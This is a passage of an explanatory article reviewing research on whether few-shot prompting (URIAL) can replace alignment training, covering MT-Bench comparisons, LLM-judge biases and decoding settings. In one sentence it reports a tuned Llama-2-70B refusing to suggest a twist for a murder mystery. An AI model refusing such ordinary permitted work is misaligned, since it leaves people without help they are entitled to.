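# "Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following?": a test of alignment by prompting alone

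## The claim under test: three examples in a prompt can replace alignment training

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne, tests whether a few example answers in the prompt can make a language model trained only to predict text work as an assistant, without changing its weights. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, models prompted this way mostly scored below the assistant versions their developers had released, and far below them on the second turn. Adding good examples to the prompt narrowed the first-turn gap but did not close it.

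*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following?* tests a claim by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023). They reported in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that three carefully written examples in a prompt could match or even beat the usual alignment training on strong models.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, a base model continues the text, which may or may not produce an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then drifted to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the place of 2009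 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with assistant training, answered in two sentences, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms. Lin and colleagues list other habits of base models, such as repeating the question or making up new ones.

Developers usually deal with this by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output). In instruction fine-tuning, the training data are pairs of instructions and good answers. Many developers then add training on human preferences, most famously reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT:

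1. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's scores.

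Lambert explains that instruction fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular tokens, one at a time, while RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model what kinds of response to avoid. Current practice adds a third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but the dispute over prompting began with the first two.

With in-context learning, the user puts some examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. The model's weights don't change, so without the examples it behaves as it did before. Researchers had mostly studied this on narrow tasks like classification. Using it to make a base model act as a general assistant is called in-context alignment.

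Ouyang and colleagues had already run a similar comparison. They gave the largest GPT-3 a prompt with examples, meant to make it better at following instructions, and human labelers compared its outputs with those of an InstructGPT model of the same size. The labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85% when GPT-3 had no such prompt. The prompt helped, but GPT-3 remained well behind InstructGPT. However, the comparison used only one base model, which was old by 2023.

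### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The argument for trying again came from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper largely from Meta. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning which of the many kinds of text it can produce is right for a user. If that is correct, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

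Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing dataset of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They deliberately varied the questions, while the answers shared one helpful style. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning.

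Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In side experiments on a smaller model, filtering the data for quality improved the results, but using up to sixteen times as much data did not.

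These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, and people strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also concede that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. The experiment does show that a strong base model needs surprisingly little fine-tuning before people find its answers good. It is weaker evidence about where the ability comes from, because training on 1,000 examples still changed the weights.

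### Comparing a base model and its tuned version, token by token

Lin and colleagues went looking for more direct evidence. They wanted to locate the places in an answer where alignment training makes a difference, and their method was simple:

1. Give a question to the instruction-tuned model and let it write a complete answer, always taking its most probable next token (this is called greedy decoding).
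2. Go through the answer one position at a time. At each position, give the base model the question plus everything the tuned model has written up to that point, and read off the base model's probabilities for the next token.
3. Find the rank of the tuned model's actual token in the base model's list.

Let *q* be the question and *o*ₜ the token at position *t*. Let η be the rank of *o*ₜ among the base model's predictions when the model receives *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁. A position is "unshifted" if η = 1, "marginal" if η is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if η is greater than 3.

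One of their examples is a question about who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the tuned model continued with "artists", to which it gave a probability of 48%. Given the same text, the base model ranked "writers" first at 58% and "artists" third at 13%. That position is marginal. The names of the two creators, which are the main content of the answer, come earlier in the sentence.

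Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens in the answers from Llama-2-7B's chat version were the top prediction of Llama-2-7B itself (a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters), and 92.2% were in its top three. The 2024 conference version of Lin and colleagues' paper gives the share of shifted tokens, those outside the base model's top three, for three pairs of models. It was 7.8% for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 4.8% for Llama-2-7B and Vicuna (an assistant that an outside team fine-tuned from it), and 5.2% for the base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral.

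The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "cannot", "sorry", and the first piece of "Remember", which typically opens a closing reminder. The marker that ends a text tops all three lists, so the tuned models had partly learned when to stop. Shifts were also most common near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in an answer comes from the base model and that a suitable opening can bring it out. For example, a base model given "Thank you for asking! The" could continue fluently by itself.

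This is good evidence that the two models contain much the same knowledge, but weaker evidence that they differ little in practice. The base model never had to write an answer alone, because at every position it was given the tuned model's text so far. And 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens. If one of them is an early "cannot", the whole answer turns into a refusal. Testing how a base model performs without a tuned model's guidance requires having it write the whole answer itself.

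### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long and has two parts.

The first part is a set of rules adapted from the standing instructions of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. It introduces what follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. Under the rules, the assistant should give helpful, honest, well-structured and detailed answers in an engaging tone, must not produce harmful content, and may decline to discuss controversial topics.

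The second part is three demonstrations, each a question with a model answer. One asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer declines while offering sympathy and better options. Another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The last asks for common types of renewable energy. A plain answer to that would be a list of five names on one line. The restyled answer has this shape:

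- **Opening:** a greeting, and a phrase that takes up the question and announces a list.
- **Body:** five numbered items, each with a topic, a colon and some explanation. "Solar Energy", for instance, leads into what solar panels do.
- **Close:** a sentence on the advantages and challenges of all five, then an invitation to ask more.

The user's question comes last, under the same heading as the earlier questions, with an empty space for the answer. The base model is only continuing a document, but the most likely continuation is an assistant's answer in the same style as the earlier ones. Since the text before the user's question never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result for every question.

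URIAL is a family of prompts. Most of the team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose public code repository lists the version used in the original experiments as an older one. The repository also lists suggested newer versions, one of which contains no refusal. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues print keeps the demonstration about renewable energy, but its other demonstrations are a maths word problem and a guide to deep-frying a turkey.

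### The original test, and what it left open

Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 instructions from existing test sets. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary instructions on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT graded the answers to the other 200, which were malicious or provocative, for safety. The table gives the averages over all six aspects. "Question only" means the base model received the question in a simple template, with no rules or demonstrations.

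| Base model | Question only | With URIAL | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B beat their tuned versions, and Llama-2-70B came close to ChatGPT (4.75). The weaker Llama-2-7B did not match its tuned version. Lin and colleagues took this to mean that the better the base model, the less alignment training matters.

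The style of the demonstrations seems to have mattered a lot. On Llama-2-7B, three plainly written examples averaged 3.18, and three examples picked from a large database for their similarity to each question averaged 3.72. URIAL averaged 4.33, but it also added rules and a sample refusal, so the difference was not due to style alone. URIAL's largest gain over the plain examples was in safety, from 1.97 to 4.29.

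Only one of the two wins was over a model trained with RLHF, Llama-2-70B's chat version, and the margin was 0.07 points. Mistral-7B's tuned version had gone through instruction fine-tuning alone. Both tuned models also had faults. Llama-2-70B's refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and Mistral's denied that Facebook had changed its name. Beating these models shows that their particular training was imperfect, but it doesn't show that training is unnecessary.

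The choice of grader may also have affected the results. Lin and colleagues modeled the demonstrations on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, then used OpenAI's models to grade the answers, with engagement as one of the criteria. Human annotators who checked 100 examples favored the same side as the grades, but much less decisively. Against Mistral's tuned version, they preferred URIAL's answer in 20.0% of cases and the tuned model's in 8.9%, and called the rest ties. For Llama-2-70B, 75.1% were ties.

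As Zhao and colleagues point out, only 8% of the instructions came from MT-Bench, the established benchmark they later used, and the test covered few base models. There was even less evidence on longer conversations. Lin and colleagues wrote that URIAL could handle them if one appended the earlier exchanges to the prompt as additional examples. Their only support was a case study, without scores, in which Llama-2-7B helped a user with a Bloody Mary over four turns. The conversation is coherent, but the model greeted the user again in three of its four replies, as the demonstrations do, and when the user asked for a name for the new drink, its ten suggestions included "The Bloody Mary". Zhou and colleagues had already found that LIMA conversed much better once its training data included a few dialogues, and URIAL's demonstrations contain none.

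Lin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the scenarios in their evaluation and wrote that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. In their results by category, the open models, with or without URIAL, were weak on coding and mathematics compared with OpenAI's.

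## Prompted base models against instruction-tuned models on MT-Bench

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, an established benchmark. They tested nine base models with the URIAL prompt against the instruction-tuned versions from the same developers. The tuned versions did better on the first turn in seven cases and on the second turn in all nine.

### How MT-Bench works

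MT-Bench tests whether a model can answer a question and then a follow-up. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes its 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a supplied text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities. The follow-up often depends on the first answer. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 and asks for *f*(2), then for an *x* such that *f*(*x*) = 0. Since *f*(2) is 0, a model that gets the first part right already has the answer to the second.

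GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. When it grades the follow-up answer, its prompt contains the whole conversation, because Zheng and colleagues found that it could otherwise misidentify what the assistant had said earlier. A model's first-turn and second-turn scores are each the average of 80 grades.

To check GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4's grades agreed with a human vote 85% of the time on the first turn and 84% on the second, while two humans agreed with each other 81% and 82% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with human votes somewhat less often than a second human did, especially on the second turn (59% against 67%). Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

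### Nine base models and their tuned versions

Seven of the nine URIAL scores, and the score for GPT-4, come from the URIAL team's own repository at AI2. Zhao and colleagues produced the other two by running the prompt on Mixtral-8x22B, a larger Mistral model, and on the base version of GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them access. Careless use of the prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores. The tuned models are the developers' official releases, and Zhao and colleagues note that some third-party versions score higher.

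The table gives five of the nine pairs.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat the instruction-tuned model only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two base models for which Lin and colleagues had reported their wins. In the other seven pairs, the tuned model led by 0.50 to 1.45 points.

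Both of URIAL's wins are too small to mean much. The tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 8.06 in the main comparison and averaged 7.92 over three runs in another experiment, so a score can move by more than 0.1 with no change to the model. Having only 80 questions adds uncertainty. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the average is 2.5/√80, or about 0.28, which is larger than either win. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some but not all of this error.

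*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which presents a rival benchmark, documents the same weakness in MT-Bench, which can separate strong models from weak ones but is poor at telling similarly strong models apart. MT-Bench's ranking of models had a correlation of 89.9% with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. On a measure that accounts for uncertainty in the rankings, agreement was only 22.6%.

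Instruction-tuned models overtook prompted base models in the newer releases. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the prompted first-turn score rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Between the first and second releases of Mistral-7B, the prompted score fell from 7.49 to 6.99, while the tuned score rose from 7.31 to 8.06. This suggests that URIAL's early wins were due in large part to the weakness of the tuned models it was compared with. It also counts against Lin and colleagues' idea that alignment training matters less as base models improve. The prompt may explain part of the gap, since Zhao and colleagues found that the best demonstrations can differ from one base model to another, and URIAL's were written before most of these models existed.

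### A judge that rewards style

AI judges can put a lot of weight on how an answer sounds. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had such judges score each answer overall and on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. They then altered one model's answers. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

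Feuer and colleagues used a different benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, and warn against assuming that every AI judge behaves this way. But there are signs of the same behavior on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations, which raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on 77 times as much text raised that score only to 6.00, though it raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 37.3 to 47.1.

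A judge that rewards style could bias the comparison in either direction. If a base model picks up the ChatGPT-like style of URIAL's demonstrations more easily than the substance, the judge will overrate it, and the real gap is wider than the measured one. But preference training also makes answers more appealing to such judges, which would make the tuned models look better than they are. In one of Feuer and colleagues' experiments, it raised a model's judged score from 18.0 to 40.8, while the model's score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Without separate grades for correctness, we can't tell which effect is larger, so a first-turn gap of about one point deserves some caution.

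Length is probably a smaller problem. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 single-turn instructions, the URIAL team at AI2 found that the tuned Llama-2-70B wrote answers about 40% longer than the prompted base model's. But when Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists they contained, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only two cases. The GPT-4 row has a different weakness because GPT-4 graded its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, but the researchers had too little data to call this a bias.

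### Where the points go missing

Zhao and colleagues also break the scores down by category, averaged over both turns. Across nine models and eight categories, the tuned model won 62 of the 72 comparisons, URIAL won nine, and one was a tie. All nine URIAL wins came from Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mixtral.

| Category | Llama-3-70B with URIAL | Llama-3-70B tuned | GPT-4-Base with URIAL | GPT-4 |
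|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.35 | 7.85 | 5.55 | 8.55 |
| Mathematics | 3.80 | 7.35 | 5.98 | 6.80 |
| Reasoning | 4.95 | 6.25 | 6.90 | 9.00 |
| Extraction | 6.20 | 9.75 | 8.20 | 9.38 |
| Humanities | 8.00 | 10.00 | 5.93 | 9.95 |
| Roleplay | 7.25 | 9.30 | 6.90 | 8.90 |
| Science and technology | 8.55 | 9.60 | 6.45 | 9.70 |
| Writing | 8.10 | 9.80 | 6.10 | 9.65 |

For Llama-3-70B, the largest gaps are in coding, mathematics and extraction, at about 3.5 points each. Answers in these categories are often either right or wrong, so the judge's preference for a certain style is a less convincing explanation for the gaps. The judge can still make mistakes, though. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only three when they gave it a reference answer.

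GPT-4-Base shows almost the opposite pattern. It came within a point of GPT-4 in mathematics but trailed it by four points in the humanities, where its 5.93 was well below the 8.08 that Llama-2-7B got with the same prompt. GPT-4-Base surely contains more knowledge of the humanities than the much smaller Llama-2-7B, so its low score must come from how it behaved under this prompt, and its weak second turn accounts for much of it. Each figure in the table averages only 20 grades, so a half-point difference within one category means little.

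### The second turn

Follow-up questions are hard for tuned models as well. Across the nine pairs, the tuned models lost an average of 0.6 points between the first and second turns, and only GPT-4 didn't lose any. The prompted base models lost an average of 1.8 points. Harder questions would therefore account for about a third of the prompted models' drop, but not the rest.

The drop was already visible in the URIAL team's own results. AI2's repository lists results for 11 base models prompted with URIAL, from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma to Llama-2-70B, and all of them scored 1.0 to 2.4 points lower on the second turn than on the first.

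The demonstrations are the likely cause. At the second turn, the prompt contains the rules, the three demonstrations, the first question with the model's own answer, and the follow-up. Each demonstration has a standalone question, so none shows a user referring back to an earlier answer or an assistant revising one. The base model is therefore continuing a pattern of unrelated questions. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the single-turn examples lead the model to keep answering in one style without adapting to the conversation.

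With suitable decoding settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 had a second-turn score of 5.68 with no prompt and 5.55 with URIAL. The difference is tiny, but the same prompt improved the first-turn score. When Zhao and colleagues added more single-turn demonstrations, the second-turn score kept falling and ended up below that of the unprompted model.

"Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following?" also tests parts of the URIAL prompt on the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2. With the rules alone, the model's second-turn score was 7.15, almost the same as the 7.18 it got with no prompt. Adding one or two of the demonstrations lowered the score to about 6.8. The drop is modest and varied with the choice of demonstrations, but it suggests that single-turn examples can worsen second-turn answers even in a model that can already hold a conversation.

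### Repairing it with two-turn demonstrations

If single-turn demonstrations cause the problem, two-turn demonstrations should help. Zhao and colleagues left this test to future work in the first version of their paper, from May 2024, and report it in the final version. They had a language model add a follow-up question and an answer to each single-turn example. Extending URIAL's three demonstrations this way improved the scores on both turns.

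They also tried keeping URIAL as it was and adding three two-turn examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 synthetic instructions with high-quality answers. In one variant, short labels told the model which examples were single-turn and which were multi-turn. The second-turn scores were:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 5.88 | 6.43 |
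| The same, with labels | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| No prompt, tuned version | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompt closed a little over half of the second-turn gap for Llama-3.1-8B and a little under half for Mistral. Much of that gap in the main comparison therefore comes from the URIAL prompt, not from a limit of in-context learning. The remaining gap is about a point for both models, similar to the gap on the first turn. More examples of the same kind don't seem likely to close it, since six two-turn examples did no better than three. The labels also sometimes lowered the first-turn score.

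Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar effect with fine-tuning. They held ten live conversations with LIMA, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 single-turn examples. LIMA could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. The researchers labeled 15 of its 42 replies as failures.

Zhou and colleagues then wrote ten dialogues, adapted 20 more from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. In ten new conversations with the same opening prompts, one of the 46 replies failed. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Comparing whole conversations, they judged the new model significantly better in seven and tied in three.

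The change in the failure rate is large, though the test had only ten conversations and people who grade their own model may be generous. In both papers, a few examples of dialogue, whether in the training data or the prompt, made a big difference to a model that had seen only single questions. These results don't show which method works better, because the two teams used different models and tests.

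### Tuned models also do worse in conversation

By 2026, tuned models scored so high on MT-Bench that it was hard to see how much quality they still lost over several turns. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, measured that loss more directly. They took single instructions from an existing test set and placed related questions and answers before them, making conversations of up to eight user turns. The final instruction always made sense without the earlier turns. GPT-4.1 then judged a model's answer within the conversation against the same model's answer to the instruction alone. If the conversation makes no difference, the in-conversation answer should win about 50% of the time.

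Nine of the ten tuned models fell below 50%. GPT-5 Chat and the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which also appears in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, each won 40.2% of the time, and GPT-5.2 won 47.6%. Only Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, at 53.2%. So alignment training as developers practice it doesn't remove the loss in conversation, and it would be wrong to hold prompted base models to a standard of no loss.

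But these figures don't explain away the drop on MT-Bench. Graf and colleagues did not test prompted base models, and their final instructions never required a model to use its earlier answers, as MT-Bench's follow-ups often do. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost about half a point on MT-Bench's second turn, while its base model with URIAL lost 1.6 points.

Graf and colleagues also fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from AI2, on 10,000 additional synthetic conversations. Its win rate against its own single-turn answers rose from 30.1% to 41.9%. When they cut the same conversations down to their first turn, the rate still reached 40.2%, so most of the gain on this measure didn't depend on the later turns. The full conversations had a clearer advantage when the judge compared the model's answers with a stronger model's. In that comparison, the win rate rose from 10.0% to 20.7%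 with full conversations and to 16.9% with the shortened ones.

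## What the prompt contributes, and whether more examples close the gap

URIAL's demonstrations account for only a small part of its MT-Bench score. With URIAL's decoding settings and no demonstrations, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, and adding the URIAL prompt raised this to 7.00. Better demonstrations further narrowed the gap to the tuned models, but adding more of them soon stopped helping.

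### Decoding settings

At each step, a language model produces a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding settings are the rules for picking the next token from these scores. URIAL uses three of them:

- Temperature (*τ*) sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The program divides every logit by *τ* before converting the logits to probabilities. With *τ* = 0.5, two tokens at 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. A temperature of 0 means always taking the most probable token.
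- Top-p cuts off unlikely tokens. With top-p = 0.9, the program samples only from the smallest group of most probable tokens that together have 90% of the probability. With top-p = 1, every token stays available.
- The repetition penalty (*θ*) discourages tokens that have already appeared. The program divides such a token's logit by *θ* if the logit is positive and multiplies it by *θ* if it is negative, which lowers it either way. A penalty of 1 has no effect, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 1.3 as the typical range.

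For MT-Bench, URIAL's code sets these to 0, 1 and 1.15. Lin and colleagues report using a repetition penalty of 1.1 in their own test, applied only to base models to prevent repetitive output. By default, MT-Bench varies the temperature by question type and applies no repetition penalty.

Zhao and colleagues varied the temperature and top-p for Mistral-7B-v0.2 while keeping the penalty at 1.15. The unprompted base model was very sensitive to these settings, especially temperature. With URIAL, all combinations gave similar scores except temperature 1 with top-p 1, which allows very unlikely tokens. The tuned version did about equally well with every combination. Because URIAL makes the base model less sensitive to sampling settings, it helps more under ordinary settings than the difference between 6.61 and 7.00 suggests.

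In the first version of the paper, the unprompted model scored only 2.93. Both versions report greedy decoding and a penalty of 1.15, so the stated decoding settings don't explain the increase. The text placed around the question may have been different, or the earlier run may not have used the settings described, but both are guesses.

Examples matter more on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on MT-Bench, and models without them look much worse. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, uses GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and adjusts the win rate for length. Answers that earn decent grades on their own can still lose almost every comparison with such a strong opponent. Mistral-7B-v0.2 had a win rate of 2.9% with no example and 12.0% with a single random example from SkillMix. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 3.0% to 8.7%.

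However, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the SkillMix examples that Zhao and colleagues print, and it is also both the opponent and the judge. URIAL's three demonstrations, which have a different origin, reached only 8.1% with Mistral. Some of the gain from SkillMix may come from imitating the judge's style.

### Does the repetition penalty hurt coding and mathematics?

The main comparison applied a repetition penalty only to the base models. This could hurt them in coding and mathematics, where a correct answer has to repeat brackets, variable names and digits. Suppose the correct next token is a bracket that has already appeared, with a logit of 20, and the best unused token has a logit of 18. Greedy decoding would normally pick the bracket, but a penalty of 1.15 lowers its logit to 17.4, so the wrong token is picked instead.

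Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, explain that a high penalty can stop a model from using tokens it needs all the time, such as spaces and periods. They tested several strengths on two reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller model did about as well with a penalty of 1.1 as with none, but its accuracy was close to zero at 1.5. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) examines how such penalties damage structured output.

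Neither paper tests prompted base models on MT-Bench, so we can only infer that the penalty lowered their scores there. The penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The first version of Zhao and colleagues' paper lists no penalty for Mixtral-8x22B, which with URIAL still trailed its tuned version by 1.9 points in coding and 1.2 in mathematics. Those gaps are much smaller than Llama-3-70B's, as one would expect if the penalty did some harm, but the two models differ in many other ways.

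### What sampling alone can draw out of a base model

Later work suggests that ordinary decoding leaves some of a base model's ability unused. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced power sampling, which sharpens the probabilities of whole answers by raising each to the fourth power, whereas a low temperature sharpens probabilities one token at a time.

Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can favor different openings. Suppose that opening A has one continuation, with a probability of 40%, and opening B has two, with 30% each. A low temperature favors B, because 60% is more than 40%. Power sampling favors A, because 0.4⁴ is more than twice 0.3⁴. Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so power sampling is approximated by repeatedly cutting a draft at a random point, having the model rewrite the rest, and keeping or rejecting the new version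 depending largely on its probability under the base model.

Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, solved 49.8% of 500 mathematics problems with ordinary sampling, 62.8% at a low temperature and 70.6% with power sampling. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it solved 74.0%. Lowering the temperature alone gave more than half of the gain from power sampling. Power sampling beat the trained model on coding, by 62.2% to 56.1%, though that model had trained only on mathematics. On the mathematics problems, power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

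The results on general instructions are more relevant to URIAL, but the improvement is much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 7.1% with ordinary sampling, 5.3% at a low temperature and 8.6% with power sampling.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on newer models and found smaller gains. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the same kind of mathematics problems from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain. The baseline used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, so it already included part of the benefit that Karan and Du measured.

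### What the base model takes from the demonstrations

If the examples only showed the model a format, it might not matter whether each answer fits its question. Earlier work by Min and colleagues had found something like this for classification, where random labels in the examples did surprisingly little harm. Zhao and colleagues tried the same with open-ended answers, using URIAL's three demonstrations and then a stronger set of six. These are the first-turn scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

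| Contents of the prompt | Three demonstrations | Six demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| No demonstrations | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 3.73 | 4.36 |
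| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.69 | 2.13 |

With three demonstrations, the answers alone gave most of the benefit, and adding the questions raised the score by only 0.12 points. This supports the view that URIAL works mainly by showing the model what an assistant's answer looks like. With six demonstrations, adding the questions raised the score by 0.83 points, about half of the total gain over the unprompted model, so in this case the model did benefit from seeing how an answer responds to its question.

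Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 2.13, on a scale that starts at 1. The prompt contained the same answers as the best one, so their style and facts were unchanged. The model probably picked up the mismatch as part of the pattern and gave answers that didn't fit the user's question either. So a base model picks up more from demonstrations than their style, and consistently bad pairings can be much worse than no examples.

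Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content matters and that correct style matters even more. The evidence that style matters more is less consistent. Mismatched answers lowered the scores of both models, but the most harmful kind of mismatch differed. With six demonstrations, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored lowest, at 1.50, with random answers from other categories, and still scored 5.59 when the answers were shifted by one question. For Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the answers did more harm.

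Giving demonstration questions without answers also lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues found that the tuned Mistral model then sometimes answered every question in the prompt, including the ones meant as demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues tested every combination of URIAL's three demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the written rules. The first-turn score rose as they added demonstrations, but the rules had no clear effect on either turn. This result provides little evidence about safety, because the rules printed in the paper call for well-structured and thorough answers and don't mention harmful requests.

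### Adding more examples

Lin and colleagues had seen little reason to go beyond three demonstrations. But newer base models accept much longer prompts, and researchers had found that many examples work better than a few on tasks such as translation, summarization and classification. Zhao and colleagues tried using many examples from SkillMix data, which consists of synthetic instructions and answers. To make this data, language models first list skills that an assistant needs. A strong model then writes an instruction and an answer that involve two of these skills, picked at random. In one example, which combines developing training programs with digital proficiency, the user wants to plan a computer course for seniors, and the answer is a long, structured guide.

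Random sets of three SkillMix examples did as well as URIAL or better, so the careful hand-editing of URIAL's examples is unnecessary if good examples from a strong model are available.

Zhao and colleagues then added random SkillMix examples to URIAL, up to a total of 50 demonstrations for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the results over five random draws. The first-turn score rose but leveled off after 10 to 30 examples, still below the tuned models. The quality of the examples also mattered, as those from Evol-Instruct, an older synthetic dataset, did not bring the same improvement.

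AlpacaEval 2.0 shows a similar plateau, this time with SkillMix examples alone:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

One plausible reason for the plateau is that random examples of assistant behavior add little once the style is clear. More translation examples can help because they may contain a word or construction that the next text needs, whereas a guide to teaching seniors about computers doesn't help a model solve an algebra problem.

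### Searching for better examples

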